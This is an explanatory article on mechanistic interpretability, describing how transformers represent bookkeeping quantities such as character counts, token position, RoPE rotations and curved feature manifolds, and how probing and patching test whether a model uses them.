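# How Transformers Keep Track of Text: Character Counts, Line Lengths, Bracket Depth, List Order and Attention Sinks

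## What a transformer reads, and how researchers look for counters inside it

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind ChatGPT, Claude and most other current language models. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. The network then assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a program picks one, appends it to the text and runs the network again. The network receives each token only as an integer, its entry number in a fixed vocabulary. The integer for "fathers" does not indicate that the word has seven letters, and no integer marks the edge of the page.

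Yet if a document breaks its lines at 50 characters, a model continuing it will usually do the same. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. In one of their sample texts, the Gettysburg Address wrapped at 40 characters, the first line is "Four score and seven years ago our", which has 34 characters. Adding a space and the next word, "fathers", would bring it to 42, so the line ends there. To predict that break, a model needs the character count (the number of characters since the last newline, including the current token) and the line width (the maximum number of characters per line that the document appears to follow). Line width minus character count gives the characters remaining. The input states none of these, and the model has to infer the width from earlier lines. The first line shows only that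 the limit is between 34 and 41. The second line has 40 characters and ends before the word "a", which narrows the limit to 40 or 41.

Character count is a bookkeeping variable, which is a quantity the model tracks about the layout or progress of the text rather than its subject matter. Other examples are a token's position in the sequence, the number of brackets still open, the indentation of a block of code, and the row and column of a table cell. Models also track an item's position in a list, how often a word has occurred, and how much of their own answer remains to be written. Attention sinks and massive activations carry no information about the text, but they belong to the same subject because they support the computation that everything else depends on. An attention sink is a token that receives a large share of the model's attention regardless of its content, and a massive activation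 is an extremely large value in a few coordinates of the network's internal vectors.

### The parts of a transformer

The network first replaces each integer with a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. This vector is the start of the token's residual stream. Each layer reads the stream, computes something from it and adds the result, so at any depth the stream equals the original vector plus everything earlier layers have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel. It does no processing itself, and what one layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. Because the vector has many dimensions, layers can write different facts along different directions, such as one for "seven characters long" and another for "plural noun".

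Attention heads move information between tokens. At each token, a head computes a score for that token and every earlier one, then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The matrices that produce the scores form the head's query-key part, which determines which tokens the head attends to. Its output-value part determines what the head copies from them. In symbols, the head adds $\sum_j A_{ij} W_O W_V x_j$ to the stream of token $i$, where $x_j$ is the vector of token $j$, $A_{ij}$ is the weight on it and $W_O W_V$ is the output-value part. Elhage and colleagues stress that the two parts are separable. Suppose that at the word "our" a head attends to the last newline. Depending on its output-value part, it could copy the length of the previous line, or only the fact that a line began there.

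An MLP block processes each token's vector separately. It maps the vector to a larger set of neurons, applies a nonlinear function that suppresses negative values, and projects the result back into the stream. The nonlinearity lets neurons act as thresholds. For example, a neuron could switch on only when the next word is longer than the space left on the line. In most current models, a normalization step rescales the vector to a standard size before each attention layer and each MLP block. Researchers often fold this step into the neighbouring matrices and ignore it, but it matters for counters because rescaling would erase a number stored as the overall length of the vector.

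### Tools for finding a variable

A linear probe is the easiest test of whether a model keeps a character count. A researcher runs the model on many texts, records the residual stream at some layer, labels each vector $h$ with the true count and fits a linear formula, $\hat{y} = w \cdot h + b$. If the formula predicts the count on new text, a linear model can extract the count from the residual stream. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, such a probe explains 98.5% of the variance in character count after an early layer. Despite the probe's success, Gurnee and colleagues found that the model does not store the count along a single straight line.

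Researchers use principal component analysis (PCA) to see the shape of a representation. PCA finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most and ranks them. Researchers can average the residual stream over all tokens with count 1, then over all with count 2, and so on, and plot the averages along the top few directions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, traces the use of PCA on neural networks back to Jeffrey Elman, who in 1991 followed the internal state of a small network as it read a sentence word by word. PCA ranks directions only by variance, so a high-variance direction may not matter to the output.

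Researchers must also decide beforehand what to probe for, a limitation that Yonatan Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) describes as inherent to the method. Gurnee and colleagues made little progress when they first tried to understand line breaking with only probes and interventions. In hindsight, they had trained probes for quantities that the model does not represent cleanly, such as a blend of token position and line width.

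Sparse autoencoders need no such decision. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that learns to approximate each internal vector as a weighted sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions, $h \approx Dz$, where $D$ is the dictionary and most of the coefficients in $z$ are zero. In the standard version, training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of the coefficients. Each dictionary entry is a feature. The researcher collects the texts on which a feature is active and tries to work out what they share. For instance, a feature might be active only on tokens between 35 and 55 characters into a line. Gurnee and colleagues used a crosscoder, a related method that covers several layers at once, and found the starting point they had lacked. They also found dozens of features that all seemed vaguely to concern newlines, and could tell them apart clearly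 only after testing them on synthetic text with known line widths.

All these methods read the network's state, but to find out what part of that state does, researchers have to change it. Ablation removes part of a vector, and the result depends on what replaces it. An appendix to *The Hydra Effect* (2023) distinguishes replacement with zero, the average value, noise, and the value from another input. Zero is the easiest option, but it usually puts the network in a state that never occurred in training, so performance may drop more because the state is unusual than because the information is missing.

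Patching copies part of a vector from one run of the model into another. For example, a researcher might run the model on one text whose line is nearly full, where it predicts a newline, and on another whose line has just begun. If copying the suspected count from the full line into the short one makes the model predict a newline, the copied part was sufficient. If copying the short line's count into the full one makes the newline prediction disappear, the part was necessary. Stefan Heimersheim and Neel Nanda warn in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) that the two directions are not symmetric. If a model had two copies of the count and either was enough, each copy would pass the sufficiency test but fail the necessity test.

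### Readable and used

A variable is readable if a probe can recover it from the network's vectors, and used if changing it inside the network changes the output as predicted. High probe accuracy doesn't show that a variable is used. It may not even show that the variable is readable, because a flexible enough probe can learn patterns of its own. To check for this, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed in 2019 also training the probe on random labels and reporting how much better it does on the real ones.

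That control does not help when the information is present but the model does not use it. To create such cases, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentence pairs in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task. A probe still recovered tense from one of these networks with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for the same network trained on an equal amount of ordinary data and 50% for guessing. Much of the information came from the ready-made word vectors used to start training. With random starting vectors, accuracy fell to about 61%. These were older networks, not transformers, but the argument does not depend on the architecture.

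*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) studies very small transformers, with two layers and one head per layer, trained on strings of nested brackets of 20 or more types. The correct closing bracket depends on the type of the most recent bracket still open. On the harder versions of the task, a probe's estimates of depth, the number of brackets open, correlated with the true depth at 0.67, but removing the probe's directions from the residual stream did not lower accuracy. Blocking the attention from a closing bracket to its matching opener lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 0.967 on a scale from 0 to 1, while blocking a random attention link lowered it by 0.014.

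These models may still use depth. When Sharma and colleagues intervened on the head's queries and keys instead, they found signs that the same directions help determine where the head attends. So whether depth appears to be used can depend on where in the network one intervenes. The task may also favor this result, since a single earlier token determines each answer.

A vector can also affect a model's answer when probes recover the count from it only poorly. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer, which treats patches of an image as tokens, to count up to ten simple shapes. They then replaced a shape's vector in a one-shape image with the vector of the same shape from a two-shape image. In the middle layers, this changed the model's answer from 1 to 2, although probes performed poorly on such vectors. In the final layers, probes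 on the same patches exceeded 90% accuracy, but replacing the vectors did not change the answer. A researcher who relied on probes would therefore have looked in the wrong layers. The effect was less consistent with more shapes. In one case, a vector from a three-shape image changed the answer from 1 to 2 but never to 3.

A probe's weights also don't reveal which parts of the representation matter to the model's behavior. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) breaks a truthfulness probe down into sparse-autoencoder features. Removing features chosen partly by their activation statistics flipped the model's behavior in 17.6% of cases, nearly three times as often as removing the features most closely aligned with the probe's direction.

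Interventions can also mislead. To erase what a linear probe has found, researchers usually subtract the part of the vector that lies along the probe's direction. If the output then changes, the information probably mattered, provided the subtraction did not damage something else. If the output stays the same, Barez and colleagues caution, the model may hold the information in a second place. Networks can also compensate for damage, and *The Hydra Effect* is named after this self-repair. A more convincing experiment sets the variable to a chosen value and checks for a specific result. For example, if a researcher overwrites the character count with a smaller number, the model should continue a line that it was about to break.

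### Counters before transformers

Researchers found counters in neural networks before the transformer existed. Those networks were recurrent, meaning they read one symbol at a time and carried an internal state from each step to the next. In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015) trained recurrent networks called LSTMs to predict the next character of *War and Peace* and of the Linux kernel's source code. An LSTM's memory cells follow the rule $c_t = f \cdot c_{t-1} + i \cdot g$, where $c_t$ is the cell's value at step $t$, $f$ sets how much of the old value to keep, and $i \cdot g$ is the amount to add. If $f$ is 1 and $i \cdot g$ is constant, the cell's value changes by the same amount at every step, which makes the cell a counter.

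Karpathy and colleagues colored the text by the value of individual cells and found one that started high after each newline and fell slowly with every character until the next newline. Other cells switched on inside quotation marks, comments or the parentheses of an "if" statement, and one grew stronger as the code was indented further. The quotation cell kept its value over about 230 characters, although training passed error signals back over only 100. The researchers suspected that it had developed on shorter quotations and then generalized to longer ones.

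In *Why Neural Translations are the Right Length*, Shi, Knight and Yuret (2016) studied why translations reliably come out the right length when one LSTM reads a sentence and another writes its translation. They trained a toy version with four units whose only task was to copy strings of the letters a and b. The value of one unit fell by about 1 for each letter read and rose by about 1 for each letter written. When it got back to zero, the network produced its end symbol. On strings somewhat longer than those in training, the network sometimes confused the letters but never got the length wrong. But when given 28 b's, it wrote 27, because the steps were not exactly 1 and the error built up.

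The counter in their full English-to-French system was less clear-cut. A linear formula over all 1,000 cells of a layer predicted the number of words read with an R² of 0.99 in one layer and 0.98 in the other (1 would be perfect). The best single cell in the second layer reached 0.894, and the best pair reached 0.936. Shi and colleagues concluded that these two cells contribute to the decision to stop but do not form a simple switch. Both groups observed the counters without resetting them, so their evidence concerns readability. The drift on long strings comes close to a causal test, since it ties a specific error in the output to a specific flaw in the unit.

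A transformer cannot count by adding one to a running total at each token. A recurrent network can do this indefinitely, because a layer's state at one step depends on the same layer's state at the step before. In a transformer, a layer at a given token reads only the output of lower layers, at that token and at earlier ones. A running total would therefore have to move up a layer with every token, and GPT-3, which has 96 layers, would run out of layers in under a hundred tokens. The model has to compute the count anew at each token, from the whole line at once.

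An attention head outputs a weighted average, not a total, but that average can still encode a count. If a head attends equally to a newline and the tokens after it, *n* tokens in all, the newline receives a weight of 1/*n*, so its share of the head's output shrinks as the line grows. Later layers could recover *n*, the token count, from that share. Counting characters also requires the length of each token. Karpathy's networks didn't have this problem because they read one character per step.

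## How a model knows the position of a token

The averaging that lets an attention head count also discards word order. Take "dog ate man" and "man ate dog", a pair like the one in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026), and suppose every token can attend to every other. The score between "ate" and "dog" depends only on those two words' vectors, so at "ate" a head computes the same weights and the same output in both sentences. The MLP block processes each token separately, so it adds no difference between the sentences. Each word therefore ends up with the same vector in both, however many layers the network has, and the vectors don't encode who ate whom.

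Models that write from left to right get some information about word order from their causal mask, which blocks attention to later tokens. At "ate", a head can attend to "dog" in the first sentence but only to "man" in the second. *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* (Haviv, Ram and colleagues, 2022) shows that the mask makes a large difference by comparing the perplexity of models trained with and without position information. Perplexity is a measure of prediction error, where lower is better. A model without a causal mask, which sees the whole text and fills in hidden words, had a perplexity of 147 without position information and about 4 with it. For a left-to-right model with 1.3 billion parameters, the figures were 13.10 and 13.05. Designers usually supply positions anyway, either as vectors added to the input or as a change to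 the attention scores.

### Learned position vectors

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a table of 1,024 position vectors, one for each position in the text. In the smallest version, each vector has 768 numbers, as many as a token's own vector, and the network adds the two before the first layer. Training adjusts the table along with the model's other weights. If $e_t$ is the vector of the token at position $t$ and $p_t$ is the position vector, a first-layer head starts from $e_t + p_t$. The product of a query and a key then expands into four terms: token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position. The position-with-position term allows a head to favor the previous token, for example, regardless of what the tokens are. GPT-2 can't read texts longer than 1,024 tokens because the table has no vectors for later positions.

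In *GPT-2's positional embedding matrix is a helix*, Adam Yedidia applied PCA to the table of position vectors and found that three dimensions out of 768 account for about 90% of the variance in the smallest GPT-2. Within those three dimensions, the positions trace a helix. Yedidia plotted nine GPT-2 models, some trained by OpenAI and some at Stanford, and all but GPT-2 XL show a clear helix. The first and last positions lie off the curve. In OpenAI's models, roughly the first hundred vectors are also further apart than the rest and partly use other dimensions.

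Yedidia left open why the position vectors form a helix. Commenters on the post suggested that normalization favors a helix over a straight line, because a line would store much of the position as length, whereas a helix stores most of it as an angle, which rescaling doesn't change. Gibson (2025) found that the lengths of GPT-2's position vectors vary only moderately after the first 100 positions, which fits this account. Another suggestion was that moving back a given number of tokens on a helix is the same rotation and shift from any starting point, which would suit heads that look a fixed distance back. Both guesses are plausible, but neither was supported by an experiment that changed the geometry and checked what the heads did.

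### Rotary encoding

Many later models, including Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3, add no position vectors. They use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to its token's position. In the simplest case, where queries and keys have two coordinates, the rotation for position $m$ is

$$R(m) = \begin{pmatrix} \cos m\theta & -\sin m\theta \\ \sin m\theta & \cos m\theta \end{pmatrix}$$

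and the score between a query $q$ at position $m$ and a key $k$ at position $n$ becomes

$$(R(m)\,q)^\top (R(n)\,k) = q^\top R(n-m)\,k.$$

Turning back by $m$ steps and forward by $n$ steps is the same as turning by $n-m$ steps, so the positions affect the score only through the distance between them. If $q$ and $k$ are the same vector of length 1, the score is $\cos((n-m)\theta)$. It is the same for positions 10 and 7 as for positions 1,010 and 1,007.

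Real heads have more coordinates, and RoPE splits them into pairs that turn at different speeds. In the original scheme, pair $i$ of a head with $d$ coordinates turns by $\theta_i = 10000^{-2i/d}$ radians per token, starting from $i=0$. The fastest pair turns by one radian per token and completes a full turn in a little over six tokens. With 64 coordinates, the slowest pair takes about 47,000. A head can use the fast pairs to tell neighboring tokens apart and the slow ones to tell near tokens from distant ones.

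Unlike clock hands, the rotations never repeat, because a whole number of steps never adds up to an exact full turn. *Disentangling the Expressivity of RoPE* (Jerad, Svete and colleagues, 2026) proved that a transformer with truly periodic rotations could use them for modular tests, such as whether a position is a multiple of three, in texts of any length. Conventional RoPE supports only looking back a fixed distance, and only up to a limit set by numerical precision. In the paper's experiments, it behaved mostly like a preference for nearby tokens, and it could hurt performance on tasks where distance should not matter.

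RoPE also mixes position with content. *Decoupling the "What" and "Where" With Polar Coordinate Positional Embeddings* (2025) describes each pair of coordinates in the query and key by a length and an angle. The angles before rotation depend on the words, and this shifts the distance at which the attention score peaks. A head tuned to attend three tokens back may therefore attend slightly nearer or further for some words.

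### Counting with the causal mask

Since the rotation applies only to queries and keys, RoPE writes no position into the residual stream. A model with no encoding starts with even less. Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, proved that one layer can nevertheless recover the position of every token. Their construction applies the evenly attending head of the newline example to the whole text. Its keys are all identical, so at position $t$ each visible token gets a weight of $1/t$. The first token is a special start marker, and the head copies a 1 from it and a 0 from every other token. Its output is

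$$\frac{1}{t}\,(1 + 0 + \dots + 0) = \frac{1}{t}.$$

An MLP block can then convert $1/t$ into $t$, which later heads can use to compute distances. If the query at position $t$ contains $1$ and $-t$, and the key at position $i$ contains $i$ and $1$, their dot product is $i - t$.

Adjacent positions get harder to tell apart later in the text. The head outputs 0.1 at position 10 and about 0.0909 at position 11, a difference of about 0.009. At positions 100 and 101 it outputs 0.01 and about 0.0099, a difference of about 0.0001. In general, the difference between positions $t$ and $t+1$ is $1/(t(t+1))$, so it falls roughly with the square of the position. A neuron that switches on at position 101 but not at 100 therefore needs a threshold about 90 times more precise than one that separates 11 from 10, and noise in the head's output makes later positions indistinguishable first. The same holds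 for any count that a head makes by averaging, whether of tokens, brackets or items in a list.

Haviv and colleagues found this kind of blur when they used probes to estimate a token's position. In their model without position encodings, the probe could not estimate position from the first layer, but it could within four layers. By the middle of the network, it did about as well as on the model with learned position vectors. Its estimates were accurate near the start of the text and became less accurate further in. A $1/t$ signal would produce this pattern, but other mechanisms could too.

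The probe alone is weak evidence that training taught the model to count. *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models* (2023) reports that position can be read even from an untrained transformer given random vectors as input. Haviv and colleagues also tested whether the model uses position. They shuffled the tokens before a randomly chosen one, and the model's average loss on that token rose from about 4 to about 11. The model clearly depends on order, but shuffling also breaks up phrases, so the test does not show that the model uses the position number itself.

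Kim, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Behind RoPE*, describe a different mechanism, which works without a start marker or learned weights. After one layer, each token's vector is a mixture of its own content and the average of everything before it. Tokens 50 and 51 have almost the same predecessors, so their averages are nearly equal and their vectors become more alike than those of tokens 5 and 51. The next layer scores similar vectors higher, which favors nearby tokens. Kim and colleagues proved this for a simplified transformer, then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with no positional encoding. It showed the same kind of pattern, which its learned weights made much stronger. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) had earlier reported the similarity of nearby vectors. The information a trained model gets this way may be closer to a rough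 measure of distance between tokens than to a position number.

Kazemnejad and colleagues reached a similar view of their own models. Their proof shows that absolute positions are available to models without encodings, but the attention patterns of the trained models most resembled those of T5, a Google model that adjusts each score according to distance. The models without encodings also did best overall when trained on problems of up to 20 items and tested on up to 40. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) disputes how far that advantage goes. In the earlier experiments, the models with absolute encodings had never seen the higher positions during training. When training covers every position, the 2024 paper finds that learned vectors do better, and that models without encodings do poorly at finding an earlier occurrence of a token and copying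 what followed it. That task requires telling adjacent positions apart, and a $1/t$ signal is weak for that purpose.

### Positional neurons

Models with learned position vectors receive each token's exact position at the input, and some of their neurons respond to little else. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) studied Meta's OPT models, which range from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. For each MLP neuron, they recorded how often it was active at each of 2,048 positions in encyclopedia articles, mathematics problems and computer code. They selected the neurons whose activity carried the most information about position. Some were active in certain ranges of positions and inactive elsewhere, whatever the text was about.

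Ten such neurons in the second layer of the smallest model together cover every position, and none is redundant. They have roughly the same pattern of active ranges, each shifted along the text by a different amount. A single neuron's activity narrows a token's position down to a set of ranges, and combining the ten narrows it further.

These alternating patterns disappear in the larger OPT models, although all OPT models have learned position vectors. The remaining positional neurons mark broader regions, such as everything before or after a certain point. Voita and colleagues take this as a sign that stronger models rely less on absolute position. They also found that training time matters. In their own 125-million-parameter model, alternating neurons were absent after 50,000 and 150,000 training batches but present after 300,000. A version without position encodings never developed them,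 but it had neurons that switched on or off past a certain position. That agrees with the $1/t$ example, in which a rough threshold is easier to determine than an exact position. Voita and colleagues did not switch any of these neurons off, so their results show that position can be read from the neurons, but not whether the models use it.

Gurnee and colleagues found dictionary features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that divide a range among themselves in a similar way, but the range is the character count of a line.

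### Absolute position in rotary models

RoPE is designed to give an attention head only the distances between tokens, yet models that use it still distinguish a token near the start of a text from the same token later on. In *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026) measured how much absolute position affects attention in Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. For each head, they first predicted the attention scores between pairs of tokens from distance alone, with a separate value for every distance. They then added the two tokens' absolute positions to the formula and recorded how much more of the variance it explained. The gain averaged under 2% over whole texts of 256 tokens, but it was between 25% and 31% for the first five tokens. Beyond the first 25 tokens, it was small.

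They trace much of this to the causal mask. A head turns its scores into weights by dividing by a sum over all the tokens it can see. Counting positions from 0, and writing $f(i-j)$ for a score that depends only on distance, the weight of token $j$ at token $i$ is

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(f(i-j))}{\sum_{d=0}^{i} \exp(f(d))}.$$

The sum has four terms at position 3 and 301 terms at position 300, so the weights depend on absolute position even though the scores do not. When $f$ is constant, the formula reduces to $1/(i+1)$, which is the $1/t$ of the averaging head. If distant tokens have low scores, the sum soon levels off as the position increases, and the weights depend less and less on absolute position.

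When Ruscio and colleagues removed the mask, the influence of absolute position fell to 9–35% of its previous level, depending on the model. They attribute the remaining influence to the residual stream, and part of that to the first token. This token can attend only to itself, so in a model that always begins with the same start marker, its vector is the same for every text and can serve as a fixed reference. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, replacing the marker's input vector removed 40% of the remaining effect at the first five positions. The split between the mask and the residual stream is approximate, because removing the mask also changes what later layers receive, and the models were never trained without it.

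Kim and colleagues found the same interference in a simulated transformer without learned weights. RoPE alone gave attention scores that depended only on the distance between tokens, and adding the causal mask distorted them. They observed a similar distortion in Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-4 and Qwen3-8B.

These models do not keep a token's position in a single variable. Ruscio and colleagues found the direction in the residual stream that best predicted position and removed it from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. This reduced the influence of absolute position on attention by only 3%, while switching off 52 randomly chosen heads reduced it by 17%.

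### From token position to layout

Even an exact token position would be a poor guide to where a line should end. Suppose that each word and each comma of the Gettysburg Address, wrapped at 40 characters as before, is one token. The first two lines have seven tokens each, but the first has 34 characters and the second has 40. The third, "a new nation, conceived in Liberty, and", has nine tokens but only 39 characters. A model could subtract the position of the last newline to get the number of tokens on the line, but full lines don't all have the same number of tokens. Gurnee and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku computes the character count from the lengths of the tokens.

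## How the character count of a line is represented

Gurnee and colleagues took a varied collection of prose, removed every newline and inserted new ones at word boundaries to wrap the text to a fixed width, so they knew the line width and the exact character count at every token. They used widths of 15, 20, 25 and so on up to 150 characters. Claude 3.5 Haiku adapts to all of them, and by the third line it predicts newlines in the right places with high probability.

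### Ten features and a curve

A search through a crosscoder dictionary of 10 million features found ten, all in the network's first layers, whose average activation varies strongly and smoothly with the character count. Each feature's activation rises to a peak at some point in the line and then falls. The ranges overlap, so two features are active for most character counts. For example, one is active mostly between 35 and 55 characters and another mostly between 45 and 65. The relative strength of the two gives a finer estimate of the count than either range alone.

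The ranges get wider as the count increases, so the features separate 10 characters from 15 better than 110 from 115. Gurnee and colleagues call this dilation and point out that brains represent numbers with a similar loss of precision. A count that a head makes by averaging also becomes less precise as it grows, but they do not attribute the widening to this.

Gurnee and colleagues next computed the average residual stream vector after an early layer for each character count from 1 to 150. In a PCA of these 150 averages, six directions account for 95% of the variance. The averages form a twisting curve that resembles a helix when plotted in order along the top three directions, and a more complicated twist along the other three. Such a curve is a feature manifold, meaning a curve or surface in the residual stream along which the model represents a continuous quantity. The count alone determines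 the position on the curve, although the curve bends through six dimensions. To estimate the count at a token, a researcher projects the token's vector into the six-dimensional subspace and finds the nearest point on the curve. Gurnee and colleagues interpret the length of the projected vector as the model's confidence in the count.

When the researchers rebuilt the vectors from the ten features alone and averaged them again, the resulting curve closely followed the original, with slight kinks near the features' directions.

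They also trained 150 probes, one for each character count, which together give a probability for each count. After layer 1, the typical error (root mean squared) is 5 characters, about the length of one token, which is too coarse to determine whether a word fits on a nearly full line. The estimate improves over the next few layers. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) reports similar hill-shaped features and curved paths in several open models.

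### Why a good linear fit does not mean a straight line

The linear probe from the first section had an R² of 0.985, which is consistent with a helix because a linear probe measures only how far a vector extends in one direction. A curve that advances steadily in that direction gets a high score however much it winds in the others. On a helix, the direction along the axis gives a perfect fit.

Even a flat curve with no such axis can score very well. Suppose a model spread its counts evenly over a half circle. Rescale the count to a number $x$ between −1 and 1, and place it at the point $(\cos\frac{\pi x}{2}, \sin\frac{\pi x}{2})$. The first coordinate is the same for $x$ and $-x$, so it does not help a linear probe. The second increases with $x$ throughout, and its squared correlation with $x$ is

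$$R^2 = \frac{(4/\pi^2)^2}{\tfrac13 \cdot \tfrac12} = \frac{96}{\pi^4} \approx 0.986.$$

This nearly equals Haiku's figure by coincidence, but it means that an R² of 0.985 is not enough to tell a straight line from a half circle.

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, prove more generally that if a representation consists of waves of increasing frequency, a linear probe can add them up to approximate a straight line. For a one-dimensional quantity, such as a year, the squared error shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of waves.

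An R² of 0.985 would still mean an error of about 5 characters if counts were spread evenly from 1 to 150, much the same as the error of the 150 separate probes. The standard deviation of the counts would be about 43 characters, and an error of about 5 characters corresponds to the 1.5% of variance left over.

Because the count lies on a curve, a researcher who tries to raise it by adding a multiple of the probe's direction will soon push the vector away from the points that represent real counts. The model's response may then reveal little about counting. This method would work if the count lay on a straight line.

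### Why a curve is better than one dimension or 150

A curve that winds through several dimensions can be long enough to keep neighboring character counts apart while all its points stay at about the same distance from the origin. A straight line is less suitable. If a model stored the count as a distance along a single direction, each character would add the same amount $\delta$. To keep 41 and 42 apart despite noise, $\delta$ would have to be large enough, and the vector for count 150 would then be 150 times as long as the vector for count 1. Normalization makes this worse because it leaves only differences in angle. Seen from the origin, a straight line covers at most 180 degrees however long it is, so neighboring counts would be at most 1.2 degrees apart on average.

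At the other extreme, a model could give each count its own direction, perpendicular to all the others. This would solve the problem of length and separate the counts perfectly, but it would use 150 dimensions for one variable in a stream that also has to store line width and much else. The vectors for 42 and 43 would also be no more alike than those for 42 and 90, so a small error in the estimate would produce an entirely different vector, rather than the similar one it produces on a curve.

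A curve also makes comparison easier. To detect that a line is nearly full, a model has to compare the character count $c$ with the line width $w$, and an attention head compares vectors by their dot product. If both quantities lie along one direction, the dot product is proportional to $c \times w$, which has no peak where the two match. If they lie on a circle, with an angle of $\theta$ per character, the dot product is $\cos((c-w)\theta)$, which is highest when $c = w$. Rotating the count by a further $5\theta$ moves 42 to where 47 was, so the peak occurs when five characters remain. RoPE uses the same arithmetic, but here the angle represents characters in a line. The next section covers the attention heads that use this shift.

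Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, make a broader version of this argument. Layers read the residual stream through linear maps, and a linear map of a single number $z$ can only produce another straight-line function of $z$. If the representation also has a coordinate proportional to $z^2$, a linear map can produce a peak, for instance at 42:

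$$-(z-42)^2 = -z^2 + 84z - 1764.$$

Each additional bend lets later layers read off more functions with one matrix. Modell and colleagues' working hypothesis is that this is why models represent simple quantities with curves that bend through so many dimensions. They did not test it by training models that needed different functions.

### Ringing

Gurnee and colleagues found that as two character counts move apart, the cosine similarity between their vectors falls below zero and then becomes positive again. This pattern results from fitting 150 counts into six dimensions, and it appears in the average vectors, the probes' weights and the features' directions. The researchers call it ringing, a term from signal processing for the ripples that appear around a sharp peak.

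A small case shows where it comes from. Take 12 counts arranged in a circle, which avoids complications at the ends. Suppose the ideal similarity is 1 between a count and itself, 0.5 between neighbors and 0 for all other pairs. Since this similarity depends only on the number of steps $d$ between two counts, Fourier analysis can write it as a sum of waves:

$$f(d) = \frac{1}{12}\sum_{k=0}^{11} \lambda_k \cos(30^\circ k d), \qquad \lambda_k = 1 + \cos(30^\circ k).$$

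The number $\lambda_k$ is the strength of the wave that completes $k$ cycles around the circle. It is 2 for the constant term ($k = 0$), then 1.87, 1.5, 1, 0.5, 0.13 and 0 for $k$ from 1 to 6. Above 6 the strengths repeat in reverse order, because 11 cycles look the same as 1 at these 12 points, 10 the same as 2, and so on.

In a vector representation, the constant term takes one dimension. Each wave from 1 to 5 takes two, one for its cosine and one for its sine. An exact version therefore needs 11 dimensions. If only five are available, the best approximation in the least-squares sense keeps the strongest terms, which are the constant and the first two waves:

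$$f_5(d) = \frac{1}{12}\left[2 + 3.73\cos(30^\circ d) + 3\cos(60^\circ d)\right].$$

Dividing by $f_5(0)$, which is about 0.73, gives the cosine similarities:

| Steps apart | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal similarity | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| With five dimensions | 1 | 0.77 | 0.27 | −0.11 | −0.16 | 0.03 | 0.15 |

The peak is wider, and the similarity now dips below zero and recovers on the far side of the circle. In the ideal version, the fast waves cancel the slow ones everywhere except near the peak. Without the fast waves, the slow ones show up as ripples.

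The same five dimensions explain the shape of the curve. The first wave places the counts on a circle. The second wave goes around twice as fast in a separate pair of dimensions, so a three-dimensional plot shows a loop that ripples up and down. A single linear map can still move every point one step along the curve, by rotating the first pair of coordinates by 30 degrees and the second pair by 60.

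Haiku's curve is close to this construction, although it has two ends and its ranges widen. Waves of this kind explain at most 10% less of its variance than the same number of PCA directions, which explain the most variance possible. The ringing grows stronger as the estimate sharpens from layer to layer, which the Fourier account predicts for a narrower peak.

Gurnee and colleagues got the same pattern from a simulation without a language model. They placed 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions and let each point attract its six nearest neighbors on either side and repel all the others. The points settled into a rippled curve with ringing. In three dimensions, the curve looked like the seam of a baseball, a shape that Modell and colleagues had found for colors, dates of the year and the years of the twentieth century. However, rotating the simulated curves does not generally slide them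 along themselves, so packing alone does not fully explain Haiku's curve.

The simulation and the Fourier calculation show that a rippled curve solves the packing problem well, but not that training arrived at the curve by solving that problem. Karkada and colleagues start from the statistics of the text instead. How often two months occur near each other depends mostly on the time between them, and the researchers prove that a simple word-embedding model trained on such statistics will arrange the months in waves. The months still formed a circle when the researchers deleted all the data on months occurring together, because many other words, such as "ski" and "beach", also carry information about the season. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the theory to other symmetries and uses it to explain why language models place celestial objects on a sphere.

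Both theories are about words, and no word in a text means "42 characters into the line", so they apply to the character count by analogy at best. They also assume that similarity depends only on distance, but in Haiku a gap of five characters matters more at the start of a line than near character 110.

### Whether the model uses the curve

The evidence so far shows that researchers can read the count from the curve. To test whether the model uses it, Gurnee and colleagues first removed the subspace from one early layer by setting its coordinates to zero. The model's prediction error rose sharply only where the next token was a newline. As a control, they removed random subspaces of the same size.

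Directions in the residual stream often serve several purposes, so removing a subspace can destroy more than the researcher intended. Gurnee and colleagues think this is less of a concern for the character count, because it is active at nearly every token and so leaves little room for other features to share its directions. The damage was also mostly limited to newlines, which supports their view.

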